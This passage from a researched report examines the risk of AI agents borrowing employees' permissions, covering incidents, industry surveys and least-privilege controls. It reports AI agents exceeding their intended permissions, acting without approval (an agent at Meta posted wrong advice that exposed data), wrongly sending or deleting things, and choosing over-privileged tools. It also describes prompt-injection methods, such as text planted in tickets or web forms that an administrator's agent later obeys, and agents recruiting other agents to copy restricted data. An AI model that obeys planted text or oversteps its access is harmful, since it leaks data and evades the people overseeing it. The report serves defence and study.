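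Limiting what an agent can read reduces the loss through every channel. In their test, Zenity's researchers requested only company names and deal sizes, but they noted that the attack could have requested "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach". In a typical installation, that includes accounts and contacts. If the tool could have read only the lead under review, even an attacker who could send data out freely would have received little more than the text they had typed into the form.

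### When planted text waits for an administrator

End-user credentials prevent colleagues from using an agent to exceed their own permissions. They offer less protection against injection, because the person who writes the malicious text isn't the person whose account the agent uses. An attacker with few permissions can put text in a record and wait until someone with more permissions asks an agent to read it.

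Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software security company AppOmni, demonstrated this on ServiceNow in 2025. ServiceNow's agents run by default with the permissions of whoever starts them. Costello created a user who could open support tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and had that user submit a ticket with an injection in its description. An administrator then made a routine request for an agent to categorize the ticket.

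The categorizing agent couldn't carry out the injected instructions, but ServiceNow allowed it to recruit another agent that could read and update records. The agents used the administrator's permissions to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. AppOmni reports that in other tests Costello used injections to give a user the administrator role and to email data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

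ServiceNow's permission rules worked as designed. They stopped the low-privileged user from opening the restricted ticket and let the administrator open it. Costello's first test also shows that Paz's condition about external communication is too narrow, since the data never left ServiceNow. An attacker inside the company needs only a place the agent can write to and the attacker can read.

If P is everything the person who planted the text is allowed to do, that person can gain up to (U∩S∩T) minus P through an agent with end-user credentials, where U depends on who runs the agent. With maker credentials, the possible gain is (M∩S∩T) minus P, whoever runs the agent. End-user credentials are therefore safer when an ordinary employee runs the agent on the planted text, but can be more dangerous when an administrator does.

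The attacker's chance of reaching an administrator's access grows over time, as more employees ask the agent about the planted record. Suppose one in 20 of the agent's users is an administrator. If ten users chosen at random ask about the record, the chance that at least one is an administrator is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 users, it rises to about 92%. The agent's attempts to follow the planted text under ordinary accounts might leave traces that someone notices, but the text stays in the record until somebody removes it.

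Outsiders can also plant text. Zenity's *Zero-Click Attacks* describes hidden instructions that attackers could submit to Salesforce through public web forms, without an account. The instructions had no effect until an employee's question led Einstein, Salesforce's assistant, to read the record containing them. They could then make Einstein corrupt or manipulate records.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), Costello calls the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". Agents on the same channel could find one another by default, and administrators often didn't know that ServiceNow had grouped these agents. The attack worked only when the agents' tools could run without a person's approval. Costello recommends separating agents into small teams, so an agent that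 reads tickets can't recruit one that changes records.

AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, and Costello chose which agents to deploy, so the test can't show how many companies were exposed. But it does show that switching every agent from the maker's account to the user's doesn't by itself solve the problem of inherited access. An administrator who asks an agent to summarize tickets from the public gives it far more access than the task needs. Using an ordinary account for such tasks would greatly limit what a planted instruction could do.

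### How well agents resist injection in late 2026

Tenable, Capsule and Costello ran their tests in 2025. Vendors have since changed their models and filters, so an injection that worked on Tenable's travel agent might well fail today. More recent discoveries show that injection remains a problem in major products, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

SalesBleed still worked when Zenity reported it to Salesforce in June 2026. That month, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw that could have exposed a person's emails, meetings and private files after one click on a malicious link. On December 3, Simonovich (2026) announced in *ReLeak* three ways to steal data from Copilot through emails containing injections, without any click. Microsoft had patched EchoLeak, an earlier Copilot injection flaw with a severity score of 9.3,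 in June 2025.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a general assistant that works with the signed-in person's own data, so the last three flaws are not evidence about maker credentials. They are still relevant because researchers got around Copilot's defenses even though Microsoft has had strong reasons to protect it since EchoLeak. An agent that a support worker built quickly is probably not much harder to attack.

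However, discoveries like these can't provide a success rate, because researchers publish the attack that worked, perhaps after hundreds that didn't. A company deciding how far to trust a platform's filters would need to know how many injections get through on its own agents, with the current model, when an attacker can try repeatedly. Defense ratings don't provide that figure either. Adversa AI places Copilot Studio among its "Fortified Leaders" for defense while rating the product's exposure to attack as critical, but counting a product's controls doesn't measure how many attacks they stop.

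Filters that inspect messages one at a time can also miss an injection spread over several turns of a conversation, because each turn looks harmless alone. Capsule documented such attacks, and its product uses small language models to judge every tool call before the agent makes it. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that judging intent in this way "will sometimes work" but "cannot always work". Zaitsev has a commercial interest, since CrowdStrike sells a competing approach that monitors what agents do, but ShareLeak supports his point because the data still left after Microsoft's safety mechanisms recognized the request as suspicious.

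Even a very good filter leaves some risk for an agent that anyone can email. If a filter stops 99% of injections and attackers send 1,000, about ten get through. The damage those ten can do depends on the agent's effective access. An agent that can only look up delivery dates might reveal a few of them, while one with the support worker's full account and an email tool could send out the customer database.

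## Documented incidents and how common the problem is

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far on agents they had set up themselves. Those tests show what can go wrong with inherited access, but not whether or how often it has gone wrong in real companies. The public record contains little confirmed harm. Two cases, at the web-hosting company Vercel and at Meta, come fairly close, since both involved an AI tool and data that people should not have been able to see. But the published accounts attribute them to causes other than an agent inheriting its maker's permissions. Surveys suggest that trouble with agents is very common, though most ask about AI agents in general.

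### Real harm, exposed data and demonstrations

A database of AI incidents may count a flaw as harm even if only researchers have exploited it. For example, OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) classifies SearchLeak as an incident "directly causing harm through unauthorized data exfiltration", but doesn't identify anyone who lost data. It credits the security company Varonis with discovering the flaw and says that Microsoft patched it. Counting every entry in the database as a theft would therefore overestimate the number of thefts.

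News coverage can also blur the difference between demonstrations and real incidents. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* covers an attack on a replica of McKinsey's customer service agent, and acknowledges well below its headline that the attack may not have revealed any real records. The article contrasts this with recent thefts of Salesforce data, in which criminals used much older methods. In an attack on the software company Workday, they contacted employees while posing as HR or IT staff.

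The table separates what happened in real organizations from what researchers showed in tests.

| Case | Did a real organization's data become exposed? | What went wrong | Did an agent use its maker's access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Yes, to an attacker | The attacker used a token stolen from an outside AI tool | No, an employee had only authorized the tool |
| Meta | Yes, to other employees | An employee followed an agent's bad advice | The reported cause is the advice |
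| Agents that Microsoft's researchers describe | Probably, but with no reported misuse | Makers left out sign-in or shared too widely | Probably, in some cases |
| Tenable's travel agent | No, the records were invented | The agent retrieved other customers' bookings | Unknown |
| ShareLeak and PipeLeak | Only in published tests | Agents followed text in public forms | Probably in ShareLeak, unknown in PipeLeak |

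The agents Microsoft describes most resemble the support worker's, but its researchers report no case of someone taking data from one. Tenable showed that such theft is possible, as did Capsule, which reported ShareLeak and PipeLeak.

### The stolen token at Vercel

In April 2026, Vercel (2026) disclosed unauthorized access to some of its internal systems. The attack began at Context.ai, which makes an AI tool that a Vercel employee used, according to *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed* (Paganini, 2026). The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then reached parts of Vercel's systems and a limited amount of customer-related data.

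Trend Micro, a security company, has published a timeline that separates confirmed events from claims. Context.ai and Vercel have confirmed that the attacker used a stolen OAuth token to get into the employee's account in March. Vercel has also confirmed that the attacker then reached its internal systems and began listing customers' environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs. The claim that a criminal group later offered Vercel's data for sale comes only from the criminals. One customer said OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on April 10, nine days before Vercel published its bulletin, but Trend Micro found no other source for this.

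The breach shows that an attacker can use a stored sign-in from one tool, connected by one employee, to get into a company's internal systems. Vercel did not declare the incident closed until October 16, almost six months after its first bulletin.

However, the employee had authorized the AI tool, not built it, and the attacker needed only the token and didn't have to mislead a language model. The Vercel breach is therefore better evidence about the platforms that hold makers' connections than about prompt injection or colleagues exceeding their permissions through a shared agent. Someone who steals a usable token may be able to contact the mailbox or database directly, without going through the agent's tools. The thief could then reach everything that both the maker's account and the scopes allow (M∩S in the earlier notation), even if the maker had chosen the agent's tools carefully.

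### The bad advice at Meta

The exposure at Meta began with a technical question on an internal forum. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relies on reporting by The Information, a colleague used an AI agent to analyze the question, and the agent responded without permission. An employee acted on its incorrect response, which made large amounts of company data, including sensitive user data, available to engineers who were not authorized to see it.

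The agent responded without anyone's approval. But the employee made the change that exposed the data, and bad advice from a human colleague could have had the same result. Restricting which databases the agent could open would not have prevented the exposure. Requiring a person to approve the agent's posts might have, if that person had noticed the mistake.

### Why missing cases are weak evidence

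The documented incidents may understate how often inherited permissions cause harm. When an agent uses its maker's account, the logs show the maker's name, so an investigator may record a leak as the maker's mistake or as account theft and never learn that an agent was involved. Vercel's case became public partly because an outsider had broken in and customers needed to know. If the delivery colleague reads a refund history through the support worker's agent, there is no intruder, and the colleague may not realize that the history was off limits. Even if the company found such a case, it would have little reason to publish it.

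Another possible explanation, and a less worrying one, is that prompt injection against employee-built agents is rare for now because easier methods still work. Criminals who can get into Salesforce by phoning an employee don't need to study how an agent works. If so, attacks on agents could increase quickly once the easier methods become harder. The public cases can't show which explanation matters more.

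### How many employees build agents

Clutch, a website where businesses look for agencies and consultants, surveyed over 1,100 full-time workers in September 2026. According to *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026), 64% had tried to build their own AI agent and 95% of those had succeeded, so about 61% of everyone surveyed had built one (0.64 × 0.95). Of the builders, 91% said their agents had access to company data, or about 55% of everyone surveyed.

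Three months earlier, Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) gave a far lower figure. Section, which sells AI training, surveyed 5,026 American knowledge workers. For only 13%, the most advanced use of AI was setting up some kind of automated workflow, and 16% used a tool such as Copilot Studio or Claude Code at work. In a company of 1,000, Clutch's results would suggest that about 610 people have built agents, and Section's that about 130 have built automations.

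Three months of growth can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The types of worker don't explain it either, because knowledge workers should be more likely than full-time workers in general to build agents.

The two companies most likely counted different things. Clutch's respondents could apparently decide for themselves what an agent was. Section gave its respondents a multiple-choice test, and 82% could not identify an agent. Many people would probably say they had built an agent after saving some instructions in a chatbot. The uses that Clutch's respondents named fit this explanation. While 83% used their agents to write, edit or summarize, which an ordinary chatbot can do, only 20% used them to draft email or manage an inbox.

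Section also asked people to write instructions for an AI assistant, such as a custom version of ChatGPT or an agent in Microsoft's Copilot, and only 3.8% wrote instructions that Section considered workable. This result conflicts with Clutch's 95% success rate less directly than it seems to, because a worker can think an agent is a success when an examiner would not, and low-code platforms now write much of an agent's instructions from a short description.

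Section's 13% may somewhat undercount builders. The phrase "as their most advanced AI use" suggests that Section put each person in a single category, so the 13% might leave out people who had gone beyond automated workflows. Clutch may also have reached unusually keen users, since 71% of its respondents said that their employers encouraged them to build agents. Both companies have something to gain from their results. Section's results support its argument that companies should spend more on training, and Clutch publishes its surveys next to its listings of AI companies, including an earlier survey of 428 workers (Hicklen, 2026, *Winners, Losers, and the Real Impact of AI on Workers*).

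Section's figure is probably closer to the truth for agents that connect to company systems and act on their own, because Section used a larger sample and checked what people meant. Even at 13%, a company of 1,000 would have 130 employees building automations. If each built one, the security team would have 130 sets of connections to review.

### What access to company data means in these surveys

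Clutch's respondents most often said their agents had access to customer or client data (73%), followed by internal documents (51%), employee or personnel data (49%) and financial records (33%). These kinds of data make inherited permissions dangerous, but an agent can have access to them without inheriting permissions. For example, a worker can give an agent access to financial records by uploading one spreadsheet, which passes on no permissions, or by connecting it to the whole accounting system with a personal account, which passes on the worker's permissions.

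In Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates*, 76% of workers said their preferred AI tools lacked access to company data or the context of their work. Salesforce, which ran the survey with the polling company YouGov, sells AI that connects to company data, so it also has a commercial interest in the result. Both surveys could be accurate, because Salesforce asked about people's preferred tools, often general chatbots, while Clutch asked about agents that people had built for a specific purpose. But the difference is another reason to doubt that 91% of self-described builders had connected their agents to live company systems.

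In Clutch's survey, 74% of respondents said they knew exactly what data their agents could access. Clutch is skeptical, because an agent connected to several systems may have access to more than its maker realizes. The doubt is reasonable, since makers often don't know everything their own accounts can access.

### Agents that sent or deleted the wrong thing

In Clutch's survey, 49% of respondents said their agent had sent something it shouldn't have, such as an email or message, and 42% said it had deleted or changed something it shouldn't have.

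Tilo gives these as percentages of "employees" without specifying which employees. The same article says that 95% of employees reported problems with their agents. That can't be 95% of everyone surveyed if only 61% had built an agent, so all three figures are probably percentages of those who had. If so, about 30% of all the workers surveyed had an agent that sent something wrongly (0.61 × 0.49), and about 26% had one that wrongly deleted or changed something.

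Even so, the 49% is hard to reconcile with the 20% who used their agents for email. If both figures cover the same respondents, most of the people who reported a wrongly sent message did not list email among their agent's uses. Some of their agents may have posted in chat channels or sent reports. Some respondents may also have counted a bad answer as something the agent "sent", especially since the most common complaint, from 70%, was inaccurate or misleading information.

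None of these figures measures inherited permissions. An agent with its own limited account can still email the wrong customer if sending email is part of its job. The figures are still relevant, because an agent that makes mistakes can do more damage if it borrows an account with more access. Igor Epshteyn, head of the software company Coherent Solutions, suggests in Clutch's report that companies let an agent draft an email but not send it. This would prevent many wrongly sent messages, whichever account the agent used.

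### The one survey that asks about inheritance

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Aembit comes closest to measuring the problem. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives the full results. The alliance asked how often AI agents inherit access "originally intended for a human or system". Of the 228 IT and security professionals who responded, 19% said often, 33% said sometimes, 29% said rarely or never, and 19% were unsure.

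When asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, 31% of respondents said it operates under a human user's identity, 43% named a shared service account, and 36% named an account dedicated to the agent. Respondents could pick more than one answer.

The 31% is a share of organizations, not of agents, so a company with one such agent counts as much as a company with a thousand. The human user may also be the person making the request rather than the agent's maker. In another question, 23% said that the requester's permissions typically determine what an agent can access, so requesters' credentials could account for a good part of the 31%.

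The 31% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even if the 228 respondents had been chosen at random. The alliance surveyed people online and does not describe the sample as random. Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions, although the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

Some of the wording also makes the results sound worse than they are. The Cloud Security Alliance's summary repeats the headline finding that 68% of organizations can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. That figure includes everyone who didn't say they could do so "very clearly", so it would include a respondent who could usually tell them apart. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them.

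Similarly, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, but 53% agreed only "somewhat". People tend to agree with survey statements, and this one describes a familiar complaint about almost any software. Two of the basic figures are also inconsistent. Baron reports that 18% of organizations use no AI agents, but that only 15% don't use them in production (for real work), even though the second group should include everyone in the first. The discrepancy is small, but it suggests that some people answered carelessly or took "agent" to mean different things in different questions.

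The survey gives better evidence on why companies borrow identities. Half the respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining sign-in for a typical agent takes at least a day of engineering work, including 7% who said more than ten days. Another 32% didn't know. An employee with a low-code tool can avoid that work by signing in once with a personal account. The results also suggest that borrowed access can last a long time, since 33% didn't know how often their company replaced agents' credentials and 9% said it rarely or never did.

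### Surveys of agent incidents in general

Several other surveys ask whether organizations have had security incidents involving AI. Their answers range from just under half to almost nine in ten.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | What respondents reported for the past year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance with Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% |
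| Cloud Security Alliance with Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | At least one incident related to AI agents | 65% |
| Osterman Research for AvePoint | 750 business leaders | Published June 2026 | At least one security incident related to agents | 88.4% |
| Survey reported by Help Net Security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Published October 2026 | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | About 75% |

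The alliance's two surveys cover mostly the same twelve months, so growth in incidents can't easily explain the 18-point difference between them, although incidents probably became more common as companies adopted more agents. The October survey used the loosest wording, which included warning signs, yet its figure was still lower than AvePoint's. Differences in who responded and what they understood by "incident" must explain much of the range.

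In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Zenity, 53% of respondents said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8% said their agents never do (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, summarized this by saying that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". His figure seems to count everyone except the 8%, including the 39% who gave neither answer, so 53% is the safer figure.

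"Intended" permissions also differ from actual ones. An agent can normally do only what its account and scopes allow, so most of these agents presumably had permission to do something nobody wanted them to do. A maker may have lent the agent an account with too much access, or an administrator may have given a service account too much. The alliance's figure includes both cases, along with agents that programmers built.

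Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) found that 82% of organizations had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year. The title is misleading because some organizations may have since shut those agents down or registered them. The finding is relevant to low-code tools because respondents said that unknown agents often appeared in AI platforms with custom assistants (47%) and in business software with built-in automation (40%). However, the most common place was internal scripting and automation (51%), which usually takes some technical skill. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

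The same survey, which Token Security paid for, found that 61% had suffered data exposure. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, this means 61% of the organizations that had an incident, or about 40% of all those surveyed (0.65 × 0.61). The alliance also reports that none of the respondents with an incident said it had no material effect on the business. This is odd for roughly 270 organizations, since most companies have some security incidents with no material effect. Perhaps respondents counted only incidents serious enough to have an effect, or the question made it hard to report no effect.

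Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) has the highest figure and gives another reason to treat managers' reports with caution. AvePoint, which sells software for governing data and AI, commissioned the survey. Leaders surveyed estimated that 46.9% of employees rely on AI agents daily or weekly, but when Section asked workers, 16% said they used such tools. Section also found that 57% of top executives thought AI was widely integrated into their company's work, compared with 18% of employees who managed nobody. Leaders who overestimate agent use may misjudge how often agents cause incidents, though they could also know of incidents that ordinary employees never hear about.

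The October survey is more helpful because it separates the problems by type. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about a quarter of respondents had seen an agent access data it shouldn't have. Similar shares had seen one connect to a system without security approval or start an action that nobody had approved. Employees who connect their own accounts to agents could cause all three problems, but the figures don't separate their agents from those built by engineers. About a quarter of respondents also said that explicitly defining what an agent may do was one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Zorz quotes Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio as saying that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better but rarely reach that point.

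All of these surveys come from an industry that gains when companies worry about agents. The Cloud Security Alliance is a nonprofit, but Aembit, Zenity and Token Security each paid for one of its surveys and helped write the questionnaire. The alliance published two more for identity companies. *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026), commissioned by Strata Identity, concludes that identity systems designed for people can't keep up with agents. The other, commissioned by Oasis Security, found that 78% of organizations had no policies for creating AI identities. Sponsorship doesn't make the answers false, but it affects which questions get asked. No sponsor had much reason to ask how many agents work for years without trouble.

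### What a count of real agents would need to include

A scan of the agents companies have deployed would avoid many of these problems, because it would use each agent's settings rather than anyone's memory or definition of an agent. Microsoft's ready-made searches for maker credentials could provide part of the count, but Microsoft published them without totals.

The number of agents with maker credentials would still be too broad a measure, because it would include agents that summarize their maker's calendar. A useful scan would count the agents that use maker credentials and either can be run by other people or take in text from strangers. It would then compare what each maker's account can open with what the agent's users can open themselves. A company could make this comparison for its own agents, starting with the most widely shared.

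## Limiting an agent to the access its task needs

Moving an agent off its maker's account may not be enough, because a colleague's account or a service account can also allow far more than the task requires. Suppose the support worker's agent has only one job overnight, which is to answer customers who email to ask where an order is. For each email, it needs to look up one order and send one reply with the delivery date, but the worker's account can open every customer's record and email anyone.

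### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can apply least privilege to an agent. The table shows an example of each for the delivery-date agent, with invented limits.

| Level | What the company limits | Example for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent has | An order lookup and a reply tool, but no tool for refunds or for searching the mailbox |
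| Invocation | When it may call them | One lookup for each incoming email, then one reply |
| Arguments | Which values it may put into a call | The reply can go only to the email address stored with the order |
| Data | Which records the tools can open | Orders from the past 90 days, without staff notes |
| Delegation | What it may pass to another agent | A translation agent gets the text of the reply but no access to the database |

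A limit at one level can fail to stop misuse that a limit at another level would prevent. In Tenable's test of an AI travel agent, capping the number of lookups would only have slowed the theft of card details, whereas restricting each lookup to the records of the customer who was asking would have prevented it.

Fixing the recipient protects the delivery-date agent in a similar way. A stranger who guesses an order number can still trigger a reply, but the reply goes to the real customer. The data limit matters because the model could copy anything the lookup returns into that reply, including a staff member's private note about the customer.

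In the earlier notation, the first three levels reduce T, and the fourth reduces what the account and scopes allow. The fifth keeps the agent from passing its remaining access to a program with a different job.

Software outside the language model has to enforce all of these limits, since injected text can change what the model decides to do. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization (2026)*, an audit of common frameworks that programmers use to build agents, found that by default they enforce only the first level, controlling which tools an agent has but not authorizing each call. A maker could leave the same gap by removing the refund tool and keeping a lookup tool that accepts any order number.

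### Role masking in ServiceNow

An agent that runs as ServiceNow's dynamic user normally inherits every role of the person who starts it. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* (2026) describes how an administrator can limit this by listing approved roles for the agent. The agent then runs with only the listed roles that its current user also holds. For example, if a manager has 12 roles, including two of the three on the list, the agent runs with those two. Masking can't give the agent a role that its user lacks.

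Masking would have limited the attack in which Costello planted text in a support ticket and waited for an administrator to use an agent on it. If the administrator role had been left off the approved list, the agent couldn't have used that role to promote the attacker's account. But the agent could still have copied the restricted ticket's contents if one of the approved roles could open that ticket.

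Masking doesn't apply to AI users, so an agent that runs as an AI user gets all of that account's roles. An agent that runs overnight without an employee to start it would probably need such an account, so an administrator would have to limit the account's own roles.

The approved list can also grow as departments add the roles they need to a shared agent. ServiceNow stores each role as a separate record so that departments can do this without overwriting one another's settings, but the agent then has one list for everyone. If the personnel department adds its role, a personnel manager who asks the agent about a broken laptop also lends it access to personnel records.

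### A separate identity for each Google flow

Google's two descriptions of access in Workspace Studio seem to conflict. Google tells administrators that a new flow has the same data access as the person who created it. But Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, writes that flows don't run with their owner's full credentials. Studio creates a dedicated OAuth client, the identity a program uses to request tokens, and gives it only the scopes the flow's steps require.

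Both descriptions can be true because one concerns the owner's permissions and the other the scopes. If the support worker builds a flow that only handles email, the flow can't open a spreadsheet of refunds in Google Drive, even though the worker can. But Quinney acknowledges that a compromised flow could still expose the user's "Gmail corpus", meaning the whole mailbox.

Google lets administrators write rules that keep Gemini, its AI model, from using certain Drive files, such as those labeled "Financial". A flow with access to Gmail and Drive then can't retrieve those files through its AI steps, even if injected instructions call for it. This protection depends on someone labeling the files correctly. The rules cover Drive items, so a copy of a protected file attached to an email may still be accessible to the flow.

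A second type of rule allows an action, blocks it or requires a person to confirm it, depending on the data the flow uses and who will see the result. Quinney also describes a dashboard where an administrator can withdraw one scope, such as Drive access, from a single flow. The dashboard covers only approved testers' new flows, so most administrators will have to rely on broader settings until Google extends it.

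### Action constraints and write approvals in ChatGPT

In ChatGPT, makers can limit the arguments an agent uses by adding what OpenAI calls action constraints. The maker describes a limit in ordinary language, ChatGPT turns it into a rule, and the maker reviews the rule before adding it to the agent. A rule might let an agent send email only to addresses at one company, or read only one named Google document.

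A rule like the first would suit an agent that sends reports to colleagues. The delivery-date agent is harder to constrain because its customers use many email providers. It needs a rule that allows a reply only to the address that the order lookup returned in an earlier step. None of OpenAI's examples depends on the result of an earlier step.

Action constraints don't filter what an app returns, so a rule that limits the lookup to one order won't remove the customer's phone number or a staff note from the result. If the agent shouldn't see those fields, the company has to block them in the database or use a tool that returns only the delivery date.

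ChatGPT's other main limit is that, by default, an agent must get a person's approval before every write action, such as sending, editing or deleting something. Makers can switch this to "Never ask" or choose which write actions need approval. The default lets a person block an action before data leaves or a record changes, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading sensitive data first. An employee who approves an email without reading it could send that data out.

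The default also doesn't suit the delivery-date agent, since nobody is awake to approve its replies at night. A maker who wants customers to get answers then has a strong reason to choose "Never ask" for the reply tool. The maker must then rely on the limits on recipients and data instead of approval.

### Temporary access and permissions that combine badly

An agent may need a powerful permission only occasionally. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends giving such an agent a small permanent role and adding access for a limited time when a job requires it. Microsoft calls this just-in-time elevation. The extra access can come from a temporary role, a short-lived token or approval of a single action, and it should end automatically when the job does.

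For example, a supervisor's approval of a refund might give the support worker's agent permission to issue refunds for ten minutes. Instructions injected through an email could still cause the agent to issue other refunds during that time, though not an hour later, so the approval should also specify the order and the amount.

Microsoft describes how access tends to grow without such limits. A team gives an agent a broad read role because its first job requires nothing more. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants a broad write role instead of redesigning the first one. Microsoft recommends roles built around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, with separate roles for reading and writing. It also warns that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice. The guidance draws on common patterns and gives no figures for how often they occur.

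Narrow roles can be dangerous in combination. An agent might have access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository, each for a good reason. According to Microsoft, that agent can connect information across all four and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. An administrator who reviews each permission separately would miss this risk, so Microsoft recommends analyzing the combined permissions too.

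Connector policies are one way to break up such combinations. Copilot Studio administrators can restrict which connectors an agent may use together, although Maxwell-Stewart described this control as opt-in. A company could keep agents that read customer records from sending email to outsiders. That would work well for an agent that prepares internal reports, but it would break the delivery-date agent, which has to do both.

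Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose the delivery-date agent writes notes in a case file, and a finance agent reads the file before it pays refunds. A stranger's email could then influence the finance agent without the stranger ever contacting it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a method for finding these links before the agents run.

Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and departments, teams and files below it. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. If two files belong to the same team at depth 2, the distance is 2⁻⁵, or about 0.03. If they share only the company, at depth 0, the distance is 2⁻¹, or 0.5, about 16 times as large. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources.

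The method links two agents if one can write to a resource that the other can read, and the greatest distance between any resource the first can write to and any resource the second can read reaches a threshold. It also considers agents that can message each other directly. In the example, the case file belongs to the support department and the finance agent's payment records belong to finance, so the distance is at least 0.5. A company with a threshold of 0.5 or lower would flag the pair. Parisel provides a theory and an illustrative example, but no test in a real company. A flag means only that one agent could influence the other.

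### Access that expands and contracts

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which pairs temporary access with a ban on dangerous combinations. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more, up to a limit its owner has set. Each addition is a lease that expires, and holding it uses up a budget that refills over time. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything above the baseline.

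The price depends on how powerful the extra permissions are and how close they bring the agent to a forbidden combination. In their example, permission to read has a power of 1 and permission to write has 3. The forbidden combination, which is close to the one Paz described, is untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The price is multiplied by 1.5 if the agent's session has involved one of these and by 3 if it has involved two. The agent can't add the third, whatever its budget.

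Suppose a coding agent that already reads public comments has to repair a public project. Reading the project's code uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the project adds a second part of the forbidden combination, so both permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. In a simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent that diagnosed the fault before requesting permission to write used 93 units, partly because the charge rises with repeated requests. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

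Parkinson and colleagues also simulated an injection that told the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gained read access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out, but the ban stopped it from publishing their contents. The ban still applied after the agent lost that access, because the model might retain what it had read. They chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so the simulation can't show how well it would work in practice.

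This ban would stop the delivery-date agent from working, because its job requires all three parts of the forbidden combination. For legitimate work of this kind, Parkinson and colleagues suggest either an exception that the owner approves each time or a trusted step that cleans the data before a separate session uses it.

The second could work overnight. Ordinary software could extract an eight-digit order number from the customer's email and pass only that number to a new session, which would look up the order and reply. An attacker couldn't fit instructions into eight digits, but the agent would also never receive a customer's request to leave the parcel with a neighbor.

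### Do agents choose weaker tools if they know the difference?

The elastic proposal also assumes that a language model will prefer less powerful tools if it can see how much power each one has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this with eight models in 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three with more power than necessary, any of which could complete the task. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or skip the system's checks by writing directly to the database.

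The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would succeed. The researchers compared agents given no help with agents given a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", an instruction to prefer the least privilege, or both. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model on which labels produced the largest improvement in percentage points.

| Help given to the agent | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool |
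|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

Labels halved the share of cases in which the agent turned to a powerful tool too early, but they mostly delayed the problem. The agent often tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one, when repeating an ordinary call would have worked. Combining labels with the instruction worked much better but lowered task completion by about six points.

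In a control condition, Parkinson and colleagues labeled the tools with their response times instead of their privileges. These labels didn't reduce the early use of powerful tools on any model, so the reduction with privilege labels came from the information about privilege and not just from the longer descriptions.

The models reacted to errors very differently. Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it usually stopped and reported the errors, and completed just 19.9% of the tasks. Five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the tasks without a powerful tool, even in the best condition. The test was unusually hard because every ordinary tool failed at first. Newer models may behave differently.

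Labels take little work to add, so platforms could reasonably include them, but they are no substitute for removing a tool. If the delivery-date agent should never write to the customer database, its maker shouldn't give it a tool that can do so.

### Writing new rules for each task

A maker can't write a separate set of limits for every email the agent will receive, so researchers have built systems that narrow an agent's access automatically for each task. AgenTRIM restricts the tools available at each step, while *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) arranges permissions in a hierarchy to find the smallest set a task needs. Two other systems, Progent and PAuth, also control the arguments in each tool call, and their published results show the tradeoffs.

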